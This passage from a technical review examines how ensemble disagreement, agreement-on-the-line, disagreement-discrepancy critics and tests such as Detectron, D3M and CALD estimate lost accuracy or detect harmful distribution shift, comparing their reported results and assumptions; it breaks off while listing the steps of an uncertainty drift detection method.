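Fine-tuning usually starts from a single finished model, so the ensemble members share even more training history. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices. LoRA members that started from a model 62.5% of the way through training had a quarter to half the spread of full copies that split at the same point. The formula implies that those full copies had already lost about 70% of the spread of independent runs, which leaves the LoRA members with about 8–15% of it. Larger added matrices increased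 the spread, but even very large ones gave less than half the spread of full copies.

Penalizing similarity between members did not solve the problem. The penalty raised the spread at every model size, but it also raised each member's own loss, which largely cancelled the gain. The members disagreed more mainly because they had become worse models.

### Does more data remove the signal?

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty cannot in principle identify unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited training data, the posterior shrinks to a single set of weights and all its samples agree. Airplanes would still be unfamiliar to a classifier of cats and dogs, so agreement does not show that an input is familiar. They tested this by fitting a last-layer Laplace approximation to the features of a ResNet-18 classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed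 and detection of unfamiliar images worsened, approaching that of an ordinary network.

Li and colleagues' objection depends on the data determining every weight that matters. In a Bayesian last layer, the variance stays at its prior value along directions that no training example uses. Models sampled from a faithful posterior would therefore still disagree about the effect of the sensor that was always off in training, however many more examples were added without it. The objection is strongest when unfamiliar inputs produce the same features as familiar ones, but in new combinations or with new meanings.

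It is also unclear how fast deep networks approach the limit. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the spread of their character-level models changed little once training exceeded about 25 bytes of text per parameter, so extra data did not remove it at the scales they tested. For a fixed set of features, Li and colleagues' result is the better guide. A team that keeps refitting a Bayesian last layer on a growing dataset should regularly check that the signal still rises on examples of the shifts the team fears.

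## Can disagreement estimate how much accuracy has been lost?

On some shifts, agreement among several networks predicts their accuracy on new data to within one or two percentage points, without labels. On others, the estimate is off by five or more points. Every such estimate assumes a link between errors and disagreement, which can fail, for example, when the networks make the same errors.

### Disagreement and error in a calibrated ensemble

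If two networks are each wrong on a share ε of inputs, their disagreement rate can range from 0, when they make identical mistakes, to 2ε, when they are never wrong on the same input. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) found that this rate was close to ε for networks with separate training sets. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that this roughly holds when both networks train on the same data, as in a deep ensemble.

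In one experiment, ResNet-18s trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from different random starts had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of test images. When the networks also had separate training images, the error was 33.6% and the disagreement 34.8%. Sharing training data therefore made the networks a little too similar, so their disagreement understated their error by three points.

The explanation is calibration. Imagine repeating the training endlessly, and let q be the share of the resulting networks that choose class A for an input, while the rest choose class B. Two networks picked at random disagree if the first chooses A and the second B, or the reverse, which has probability

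$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q)$$

The ensemble is calibrated if, among all inputs with a given q, a share q truly belongs to class A. On those inputs a random network is wrong with probability 1 − q, and on the others it is wrong with probability q. Its expected error is

$$q\,(1-q)+(1-q)\,q=2q(1-q)$$

The two quantities are equal at every value of q, so they are equal over the whole dataset.

Suppose 80% of an ensemble's members vote for class A and 20% for class B. If A is correct for 80% of such inputs, the members' average error and the rate at which two randomly chosen members disagree are both 0.32. If the data shift and A becomes correct for only half of these inputs, the error rises to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The votes have not changed, so disagreement stays at 0.32 and still gives an accuracy estimate of 68%, although accuracy has fallen to 50%.

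Even before the shift, 0.32 is the error of a typical member. The majority vote chooses A for all these inputs and is wrong on only 20% of them, so the disagreement rate overstates the error when a team deploys the combined prediction.

Jiang and colleagues extend the result to any number of classes and to imperfect calibration. The gap between expected disagreement and expected error is at most the *class-aggregated calibration error*, which compares vote shares with true frequencies for every class, not only the top one. For 100 networks with different starts, this limit was 0.098 and the gap was 0.030.

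They also tested whether disagreement equals error under distribution shift, using pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained each ResNet-50 on one style and tested it on the other three. For pretrained networks, disagreement approximately matched error in nine of the twelve pairs of training and test styles. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

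### Calibration is hardest to check where it matters

Knowing whether the equality holds on new data requires knowing whether the ensemble is calibrated there, and measuring calibration requires labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular because anyone with the labels could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a preprint of the note.

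Kirsch and Gal found that calibration can worsen on new data, so one cannot simply assume instead that it stays the same. They trained an ensemble of 25 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated it on CIFAR-10 test images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. As they added images in order of increasing disagreement, three measures of calibration error rose on both datasets. All three were higher on CINIC-10. Tests on ImageNet and on the four picture styles gave the same result. The theoretical limit on the gap between disagreement and error is therefore loosest for the inputs that worry an operator most.

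Unlike the limit, the gap itself levelled off as disagreement grew, and test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, with an offset between them. Rising disagreement was therefore good evidence of rising error, though the calibration theory does not explain why. Converting the level of disagreement into an error rate, however, requires the offset, which can only be measured with labels.

Kirsch and Gal also point out that this disagreement rate measures total uncertainty, much as predictive entropy does, and not epistemic uncertainty. Averaged over pairs of members, it equals 1 − Σ s(c)², the quadratic uncertainty of the combined vote, where s(c) is the share of votes for class c. The proof also works for a single network with calibrated probabilities, where s(c) is the network's probability for class c.

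### Agreement-on-the-line

A different approach assumes only that disagreement and error change in the same way, not that they are equal. When many models are plotted by their accuracy on original and shifted data, the points often lie on a straight line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when this happens, agreement between pairs of neural networks also falls on a line, with almost the same slope and intercept. Finding the agreement line requires no labels from the shifted data.

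The procedure has four steps:

1. Run several networks on held-out original data and on a batch of new data.
2. For each pair of networks, compute the share of inputs on which their top classes agree, once for each dataset. Each pair gives one point.
3. Transform every share with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, which makes the relation straighter, and fit a line with slope a and intercept b.
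4. For each network with accuracy A on the original data, estimate its accuracy on the new data as A′ = Φ(a·Φ⁻¹(A) + b).

For CIFAR-10.1, a repeat collection of CIFAR-10 photographs, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205, while the accuracy line had a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216. For a network with 95% accuracy on the original data, the agreement line predicts 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and the accuracy line predicts 87.9%.

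Baek and colleagues got better estimates by also using each pair's own agreement on the new data. Write G and G′ for a pair's agreement on the original and the new data. Subtracting one line from the other removes the intercept:

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A_1')+\Phi^{-1}(A_2')}{2}=\Phi^{-1}(G')+a\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A_1)+\Phi^{-1}(A_2)}{2}-\Phi^{-1}(G)\right)$$

Suppose two networks are each 95% accurate on the original data and agree on 94% of it but only 85% of the new data. If the slope is 0.85, their estimated accuracy on the new data is 86.7%. The plain method would give 85%.

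One pair of networks gives one equation with two unknown accuracies, so the method needs at least three networks, which give three equations for three unknowns. The networks should also differ in how well they perform. Members of an ordinary deep ensemble agree with each other about equally often, so their points will probably form a tight cluster that gives a poor estimate of the slope. Using different architectures gave better accuracy estimates than using one architecture on CIFAR-10.1 and on foggy images, but not on satellite photographs. Saving copies of a network during a single training run is another way to get variety, and it takes less compute. Estimates from copies of a ResNet-18 saved every five epochs had an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1, and estimates from copies of a ResNet-50 had an average error of 3.6 points on ImageNetV2.

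The next table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points. *Thresholded confidence*, a method by Garg and colleagues (2022), needs only one model. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of original inputs above it equals the model's accuracy on those inputs. If the model is 90% accurate, 90% of the original inputs exceed the threshold. If 70% of new inputs exceed the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 70%. In the last column, the estimate is the share of new inputs on which a pair of models agrees.

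| Shift | Agreement line | Thresholded confidence | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered colour saturation | 0.4 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Satellite photographs, other times and regions | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Microscope images of cells, other batches | 0.3 | 3.0 | 8.7 |
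| Tissue slides, other hospitals | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras, other locations | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to plain agreement, because these models spanned many architectures, while Jiang and colleagues' equality is for repeated runs of one training procedure.

The last two rows are the shifts on which neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line. For the tissue slides, the agreement line explained only 23% of the variation between pairs. An operator can see this poor fit without labels and distrust the estimate, which is an advantage over thresholded confidence. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) states that accuracy follows a line if and only if agreement does.

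Even a straight agreement line can give the wrong accuracy, though. On CIFAR-10.2, another repeat of CIFAR-10, the agreement line fitted almost perfectly but was steeper than the accuracy line. For a network with 95% accuracy on the original data, the agreement line predicts 87.6% on CIFAR-10.2, while the accuracy line gives 83.5%. The match between the lines also seems to hold only for neural networks. Random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older models lie on the same accuracy line as neural networks, but their agreement lines have different slopes, so a team with such models can't use the method.

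### Comparing whole predictions instead of top classes

The disagreement rate ignores how confident the members are. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, tested whether measures that compare the full predictions give better forecasts. One is the Hellinger distance between two predictions p and p′,

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_c\Bigl(\sqrt{p(c)}-\sqrt{p'(c)}\Bigr)^2}$$

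which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no class in common. The others were a symmetrical form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which for two members is the same as mutual information.

One study applied the method of Baek and colleagues to each measure, using 19 image classifiers and corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The Hellinger distance had the smallest percentage error on 17 of the 22 corruptions for which every measure gave a nearly straight line, but most corruptions did not give such lines. Over all the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the median error was 8.1% for the disagreement rate, 10.2% for the Hellinger distance, 16.6% for the Jensen-Shannon divergence and 19.6% for the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

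The study also defines error to match each disagreement measure. A Hellinger forecast therefore estimates the average distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, not the share of wrong answers. An operator who has promised a certain accuracy still needs the disagreement rate.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence gave the worst estimates of accuracy, although it was among the best measures for detecting shift. At the strongest level of corruption, it separated corrupted CIFAR-100 images from clean ones with an AUROC of 80.1%, compared with 77.2% for the disagreement rate. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that it responds to aspects of the shift that do not help to estimate the loss of accuracy. For every measure, the linear relationships weakened as calibration error grew, so the agreement-line method also has the problem that Kirsch and Gal raised.

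### A critic that disagrees as much as it can

Members of an ordinary ensemble disagree only because of randomness in training. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead train a second classifier, the *critic*, to disagree with the deployed model as much as possible on new data while agreeing with it on the original data. If the critic disagrees with the model on little of the new data, the model is probably still accurate.

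Let D_T and D_S be the disagreement rates between the deployed model h and another classifier h′ on new and original data. Their difference is the *disagreement discrepancy*:

$$\Delta(h,h')=D_T(h,h')-D_S(h,h')$$

If h′ were the true labelling y\*, each disagreement would be an error, so the model's error on new data would equal its error on original data plus Δ(h, y\*). Nobody knows y\* on the new data, so Rosenfeld and Garg substitute the critic for it. They assume that the true labelling has no larger discrepancy than the critic. This is plausible because the critic is trained to maximise its discrepancy with the model, and the true labelling is not.

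The critic is a linear classifier on the deployed model's features or logits. On original inputs it trains with cross-entropy towards the deployed model's answers. On new inputs, with y for the deployed model's answer and v_c for the critic's logits, it minimizes

$$\ln\Bigl(1+\exp\bigl(v_y-\tfrac{1}{C-1}\textstyle\sum_{c\neq y}v_c\bigr)\Bigr)$$

which pushes the score of y below the average score of the other classes. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) argues that such training losses need not lead to maximum disagreement. Its replacement, which differs from the earlier loss only when there are more than two classes, significantly improved a shift detector on heart-disease records with five grades of severity.

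With n_S held-out original examples and n_T new ones, and under the assumption, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{error}_T\le\text{error}_S+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_Sn_T}}$$

Suppose the model's error on original data is 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of original inputs and 22% of new ones. With 5,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.01, the last term is 4.8 points, and the error on new data is at most 5 + (22 − 2) + 4.8 = 29.8%. With 68 new examples, the size of the smallest test set in the study, the last term would be 19 points.

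Rosenfeld and Garg compared their limit with confidence-based estimates on 11 image benchmarks. The table covers ordinary training methods, and its last column gives the share of shifts on which the estimate did not overstate accuracy.

| Method | Average error, points | Did not overstate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% |
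| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 99% |
| Critic on logits, without the last term | 8.3 | 76% |

The critic's estimates are further from the true accuracy because they are deliberately cautious. The confidence-based estimates usually overestimated accuracy, and by more as the true accuracy fell. The critic is therefore the better choice for a team deciding whether to switch a model off, while thresholded confidence is better for a team that only wants a typical figure for a report.

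The assumption can fail predictably when the network is trained with domain-adversarial methods, which push it to produce indistinguishable features for the original and new data. A critic that uses only those features cannot treat the two datasets differently, and the limit computed from logits held for only 75% of such shifts. The method also fails under pure concept shift, as does any signal computed from the inputs alone.

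*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) addresses the critic's excessive caution. Where new inputs resemble original ones, the critic is trained both to agree and to disagree, and it ends up disagreeing more than it should. Mishra and Liu train another small classifier to tell new inputs from original ones, and weight the disagreement loss on each input by the classifier's probability that the input is new. In their tests, which added a dataset of online comments, the average error fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the limit held on only 93% of shifts, down from 99%.

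### Results on natural shifts

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of label-free accuracy estimates. It covers 1,444 models, 29 shifted datasets and ten methods, including the agreement line. For each dataset, Yu and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the models' estimated and true accuracies. A value of 1 means the estimates rank the models in exactly the right order, and −1 means the reverse order.

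Agreement had a correlation with accuracy above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, and thresholded confidence did on 19. For agreement, the correlation was 0.99 on the artificially corrupted images of CIFAR-10. It was also high on several natural shifts, with 0.97 for objects photographed from unusual angles and 0.98 for cell images from other laboratory batches. But it was only 0.51 for wildlife cameras and 0.43 for a collection of six image styles. For tissue slides from other hospitals it was −0.64, meaning that models with higher agreement tended to be less accurate.

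Otherwise, the worst failures came from subgroups that a shortcut misleads. In the CelebA portraits, most blond people in the training data are women, so a model can learn to use sex as a clue to hair colour. When the new data consist of blond men, such a model is confidently wrong, and so are others trained on the same portraits. Agreement scored 0.16 there, and −0.53 on chest X-rays of sick women, the worst-served group in the X-ray dataset. As a check, Yu and colleagues tested subgroups that were single object categories, with no strong shortcut. Agreement scored between 0.68 and 0.92 on these, so the shortcut seems to matter more than the change in the mix of cases.

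Rank correlation suits a team choosing among many models. It can make a method look better than it is for monitoring one model as the data changes, because estimates that are all 20 points too high still have a rank correlation of 1 with the true values.

There is little evidence outside images and text. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) notes that researchers designed and tested both disagreement and thresholded confidence mainly for covariate shift in images and text. In a graph, a node's prediction also depends on how far its neighbours have shifted, and the tendency of linked nodes to share a label can change too. Vieira and colleagues also found near-agreement in graph ensembles, which is another reason for caution.

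### What each method needs in use

All of these methods estimate accuracy over a batch of new inputs, and none tells an operator which predictions in the batch are wrong.

| Method | Models run on new inputs | Original data needed | Work for each new batch | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain disagreement rate | At least 2 from one training procedure | None | Count disagreements | The ensemble is calibrated on the new data |
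| Agreement line | At least 3 that differ in accuracy | Labelled held-out data | Fit a line | Accuracy and agreement share a line |
| Critic | 1 | Labelled held-out data and inputs for training the critic | Train a linear classifier, from several starts | The true labels differ from the model's answers no more than the critic does |
| Critic with overlap weights | 1 | The same | Also train a classifier of new against original inputs | Also, errors are no more common on new inputs that resemble original ones |
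| Thresholded confidence | 1 | Labelled held-out data | Count confident predictions | The confidence threshold keeps its meaning |

Typical errors depend on the benchmark as much as on the method. Over the ten shifts of Baek and colleagues, the average error was 2.2 points for the agreement line, 3.9 for thresholded confidence and 6.0 for plain agreement. In Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, thresholded confidence had an average error of 6.7 points. An operator therefore cannot rely on any of these estimates alone to detect a two-point loss, but a 20-point loss should usually be visible unless the models share a shortcut.

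Confidence-based methods, which need no extra models, are also improving. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) calibrates confidence separately for each class, which corrects for rare classes and makes it possible to estimate the F1 score and AUROC as well as accuracy. The resulting tool, MOVAL, gave state-of-the-art estimates for classification and segmentation on both natural and medical images. A team without an ensemble should therefore test such a method on its own past shifts before training one.

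## Can disagreement tell harmful shift from harmless shift?

Disagreement can only partly tell harmful shift from harmless shift. Two tests, Detectron and D3M, look for classifiers that contradict the deployed model on a new batch of inputs. They can detect some harmful shifts from as few as 10 unlabelled inputs, and tests of this type are not triggered by some harmless shifts that trigger other detectors. But they raise alarms on many shifts that barely change accuracy, and the proofs behind them cover few real models. They give a yes or no for each batch and do not estimate how much accuracy the model has lost.

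### Detectron

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced Detectron, which retrains copies of the deployed model to disagree with it on a new batch of data while staying accurate on the original data. If the training data determine the answers for the new batch, no classifier of the same design can do both. If a copy does both, the training data don't determine those answers, and the deployed model may be wrong. Rosenfeld and Garg later used a similar idea to bound how much accuracy a model can have lost.

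The test has six steps:

1. Copy the deployed model f.
2. Train the copy on the original labelled data as usual, and at the same time train it to contradict f on the new batch.
3. Stop if accuracy on held-out original data drops by more than 5%.
4. Set aside the new inputs on which the copy now contradicts f, and train another copy to contradict f on the rest. Make at most five copies.
5. Record the share of the batch on which at least one copy contradicts f.
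6. Run the same procedure on 100 batches of the same size from held-out original data. Raise the alarm if the new batch's share exceeds the 95th percentile of these.

Raising the ordinary loss on f's answer would be unstable, because that loss has no upper limit. Ginsberg and colleagues instead minimize, for each new input,

$$-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq f(x)}\ln p(c)$$

The disagreement loss is lowest when the copy gives no probability to the class f predicts and divides all the probability evenly among the other classes. In a batch of 50, each new input has a weight of 1/51 in the training loss. Contradicting f on all 50 therefore counts slightly less than classifying one more training example correctly, so accuracy on the original data takes priority.

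*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* proves that such losses can miss the largest possible disagreement. In Detectron's loss, suppose that near some input the original data, whose labels agree with f, have a total weight of w_S, and the new data have a weight of w_T. The best copy gives f's class a probability of w_S/(w_S + w_T) and divides the rest evenly among the other C − 1 classes. It therefore contradicts f only where w_T is more than C − 1 times w_S, but the largest disagreement requires contradicting f wherever w_T exceeds w_S. These conditions are the same with two classes, but with five, w_T must be more than four times w_S before the copy contradicts f.

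Training for too long also ruins the test, because a large network can learn to disagree with f on any batch. On CIFAR-10, the copies eventually disagreed with f on every input, familiar or new. The gap between familiar and new batches was largest after about 50 training steps. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when the copies disagree with f on about half of the familiar inputs.

They also found evidence that the copies contradict f where it is wrong. As they added copies, accuracy rose on the inputs that no copy contradicted, for both familiar and new data. Their theorem, however, can establish only that the inputs have shifted, not that the shift is harmful. It applies when a copy is likely enough to contradict f more often on n unseen new inputs than on n unseen familiar ones. The required probability is 0.41 for 10 inputs and 0.46 for 50. Detectron does not strictly meet the theorem's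 conditions, because it counts contradictions on the same inputs that it trained the copies on, since holding some back would leave too few in a small batch.

### D3M

Detectron needs the original training data and a new round of training for every batch. Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), by Nguyen and colleagues, replaces the retraining with random sampling and works in three stages.

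The team trains the deployed model with a variational last layer, which gives each input a Gaussian distribution over its logits. The model's answer ȳ is the top class of the average prediction.

**Calibration.** D3M draws m inputs from held-out familiar data. For each input it draws 5,000 sets of logits, divides them by a temperature τ, converts them to probabilities and picks a class label ŷ at random according to those probabilities. For the k-th set of labels, the disagreement rate is

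$$D(k)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\bigl[\hat y_i^{(k)}\neq\bar y_i\bigr]$$

D3M records the largest of the 5,000 disagreement rates as a substitute for Detectron's search for the most contradictory classifier. It repeats this for 1,000 batches.

During deployment, D3M computes the same maximum for each new batch and raises an alarm if that maximum reaches the chosen quantile of the 1,000 recorded values. This step requires no training data or retraining.

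The random labels make up for the lack of variety among the sampled last layers, but they also change what the test measures. Suppose all the sampled models were identical and gave their top class a probability of 90% on every input. A random label would still contradict the top class 10% of the time. In a batch of 50, the largest of 5,000 counts would typically be 14 contradictions, a rate of 28%. If the models' confidence fell to 80%, the largest count would typically be 21, or 42%, so the alarm could go off even though the sampled models all agreed.

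The effect is larger still with τ = 1, which Nguyen and colleagues used on every dataset except Camelyon17. Drawing logits and then a label from the resulting probabilities is then the same as drawing a label from the average prediction, so the chance of a contradiction on any input is one minus the average prediction's top probability. If logits are drawn separately for each input, as the paper describes, the distribution of the maximum depends only on these top probabilities, and D3M is in effect a test of the model's confidence. Two models with the same average predictions would trigger alarms equally often, however much their samples differed.

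### Detection rates on harmful shifts

Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three shifts that lower accuracy. They trained a model to diagnose heart disease in patients from Cleveland and Hungary, then tested it on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. They also tested a CIFAR-10 image classifier on CIFAR-10.1, and a model that detects cancer in tissue slides on slides from another hospital (the Camelyon17 dataset). Nguyen and colleagues used the same three shifts.

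The table gives the percentage of shifted batches that set off each alarm, for batches of 10 and 50 inputs. The ordinary deep ensemble appears twice, once for each of two tests against familiar data. One compares the share of inputs on which any members disagree, and the other compares the distribution of predictive entropy. The domain classifier learns to tell new inputs from old ones without using the deployed model.

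| Test | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 2 | 32 | 23 | 74 | 10 | 13 |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 13 | 64 | 33 | 68 | 14 | 82 |
| Domain classifier | 15 | 98 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 59 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 24 | 82 | 37 | 83 | 97 | 96 |
| Detectron, entropy | 45 | 100 | 35 | 92 | 97 | 100 |
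| D3M | 38 | 69 | 40 | 74 | 89 | 99 |

Nguyen and colleagues compare the methods at a 10% significance level, meaning that up to 10% of unshifted batches may set off the alarm. But the rates they give for the other methods are identical to those that Ginsberg and colleagues measured at 5%, so D3M may have been allowed twice as many false alarms. The D3M paper also leaves out the earlier results for the ensemble's disagreement test and for the entropy version of Detectron, which was the strongest method on 50 inputs.

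Training copies to disagree helped. With 10 tissue slides, Detectron detected the shift in 97% of trials, compared with 14% for the ensemble's entropy. The ensemble's disagreement was less reliable than its entropy. It did slightly better than entropy on 50 CIFAR-10.1 images but detected the change of hospital in only 13% of trials. The heart-disease comparison is harder to interpret because Detectron and the domain classifier used decision trees, while the ensemble used small neural networks.

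D3M's results varied a lot from run to run. On 50 heart-disease patients, its average detection rate was 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 points over ten runs. It detected the shift less often with 20 patients (25%) than with 10 (38%), which probably reflects this noise. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the noise comes from sampling the last layer. With 200 inputs, D3M detected at least 99% of the shifts on all three datasets.

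D3M's rates are also optimistic because, for each batch size, Nguyen and colleagues searched for the settings that detected the known shift most often while keeping false alarms low. They then repeated the experiment until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on fresh familiar data, and counted only those runs. An operator can also check false alarms on familiar data, but cannot tune the test on a shift that has not happened yet.

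### What the guarantees assume

The quantile threshold limits alarms only on unshifted data. Nguyen and colleagues prove more about an idealized D3M for two classes under covariate shift. It searches all classifiers in the model class whose error on the original data is at most ε_f, the deployed model's own error. It finds the one that disagrees with the deployed model most often. This largest disagreement rate is ε_p on the original data and ε_q on the new data, and the alarm detects whether ε_q exceeds ε_p.

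If no such classifier contradicts the model more often on the new data than on the old, the false-alarm rate exceeds the significance level α by at most a term of order

$$(1-\alpha)\,e^{\,d-n\varepsilon_0^2}$$

Here n is the number of training examples, ε_0 is a safety margin on the error limit, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the model class is. With 100,000 examples and a margin of one percentage point, nε_0² is only 10. A linear classifier with ten input variables already exceeds that, with a VC dimension of 11, so the bound gives no guarantee for a deep network trained on that many examples.

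The detection guarantee holds only if ε_q exceeds ε_p. The number of new inputs needed grows in proportion to 1/(ξ − 2ε_f)², where ξ is the largest rise in disagreement that any one classifier shows between old and new data, and ε_f is the model's error rate. If ξ is 0.30, a model with a 10% error rate needs at least four times as many inputs as one with a 5% error rate.

Detection can fail even with unlimited inputs. Suppose the deployed model has an error rate of 6%. Equally accurate classifiers can disagree with it on up to 12% of familiar inputs, by being wrong on a different 6%. Now suppose a shift raises the model's error to 10%, and none of these classifiers disagrees with it on more than 10% of the new inputs. The maximum disagreement has fallen, so the alarm is no more likely to go off than on unshifted data, even though accuracy has dropped by four points. This is less likely when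 the deployed model is more accurate.

The guarantees also depend on an unusual definition of harm. A shift counts as harmful if some equally good classifier disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new data, even if the deployed model is always right. With a flexible model class, such a classifier exists for most shifts, so the false-alarm guarantee applies to few of them.

To show that the definition implies a real loss of accuracy, Nguyen and colleagues require disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's error on the original data and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between old and new inputs. Total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs. The inputs on which two classifiers disagree are one such set, so disagreement can rise by at most κ, and no shift meets the condition as stated.

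The working version of D3M departs further from the proofs because it samples last layers without checking that they are accurate on the original data. In Nguyen and colleagues' own tests, many of these samples fall outside the permitted set.

### Tests on harmless shifts

All three shifts in the detection table are harmful, so the table cannot show whether a test ignores harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, with a model that predicts death within 14 days from 900 features. They trained it on records up to the first half of 2017 and monitored batches of 200 patients from each half-year between 2018 and 2021. The data changed over this period, which includes the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, but the model's performance hardly changed. At a 5% significance level, D3M raised few false alarms, fewer than the rival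 methods.

In a contrasting test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added more and more patients over 85 to the new batches. Performance dropped clearly, and every method, including D3M, detected the change. Together the two tests show that D3M can separate a harmful shift from a harmless one, but both use the same dataset.

A year later, in *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on 14 shifts, seven of which lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. They monitored prior-fitted networks such as TabPFN and TabICL, which train in advance on millions of synthetic tables. Such a network reads a labelled table as part of its input and predicts the labels of new rows without further training.

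Their method, CALD, adapts Detectron's approach to these networks. It briefly retrains the network's last part to stay correct on a fixed set of labelled examples while contradicting its original predictions on the new batch. These two aims conflict less when the new inputs are unfamiliar, which lowers the loss on the labelled examples, so an unusually low loss triggers an alarm.

The next table averages the results over the seven harmful and the seven harmless datasets, for batches of 128 inputs at the 5% level. Top probability and entropy come from the network's ordinary predictions. The feature comparison tests whether old and new inputs have the same distribution.

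| Score | Alarm on harmful shifts | Silence on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 95% | 45% |
| Entropy | 96% | 42% |
| Feature comparison (MMD) | 94% | 17% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 57% |

CALD on TabICL had the best balance in this table, but its lead over the network's plain top probability was modest. The two did equally well on harmful shifts, and CALD raised no alarm on 57% of harmless ones, compared with 45% for top probability. The researchers also chose CALD's learning rate for each dataset using known shifted data, which gave it an advantage, though they report that a fixed rate gave similar average detection.

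The averages hide large differences between datasets. On a shift in census income data, accuracy rose by 9.4 points. CALD never raised an alarm, while 12 of the 15 other scores did so in every trial. On hospital readmissions of diabetes patients, accuracy rose by 2.3 points, and CALD raised an alarm in at least 92% of trials. On bank marketing data, accuracy fell by 4.4 points, and CALD raised an alarm in at least 98% of trials. This last shift counts as harmless only because the loss is just below the limit, and many operators would want to know about it.

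Nguyen and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can track harm perfectly. When the labelling rule stays fixed, accuracy changes only if the model errs on a larger or smaller share of inputs. A monitor that responds to the inputs also reacts to changes among the inputs that the model gets right, which don't affect accuracy.

Suppose a model is always right on inputs of types A and B, which each make up 45% of the data, and always wrong on type C, which makes up 10%. If A grows to 80% and B shrinks to 10%, the data look very different, but the error rate stays at 10%. If C grows to 15% and B shrinks to 40%, the data look almost the same, but the error rate rises to 15%. A score that measures the size of the change would be much higher for the harmless shift.

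In a simulation, CALD showed the same weakness. The researchers moved points along the boundary between two classes, which did not affect accuracy. CALD did not flag a small movement but raised alarms on larger ones. The researchers suggest adding a signal that measures whether new inputs are moving into the region where the model makes mistakes, but an operator can locate that region only with labelled examples.

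## How do these signals perform on real data streams and in working systems?

Uncertainty alarms have worked fairly well on recorded data streams. Models retrained when the alarm went off predicted better than models that were never retrained, and on average slightly better than models retrained on a fixed schedule. The entropy of a single network's predictions worked about as well as an ensemble's. In working systems, engineers use ensemble disagreement mainly for other purposes, such as setting the width of a forecast interval or choosing which inputs to label. In simulations of atoms, disagreement missed many known errors.

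### Retraining when uncertainty changes

A stream experiment replays recorded data in order, so that the model meets each input as if it were new. On such streams, Baier, Schlör and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty*, tested a method called uncertainty drift detection:

1. Train a network with dropout on the first 5% of the stream.
2. For each later input, run the network 50 times with dropout left on, or 100 times for regression. Record the predictive entropy, or the variance of the outputs for regression.
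3. Feed these values to ADWIN, a change detector. It keeps a window of recent values and raises an alarm when the average of the older part clearly differs from the average of the newer part.
4. After an alarm, obtain labels for the most recent inputs, equal to 1% of the stream.
5. Retrain on these inputs and the original 5%.

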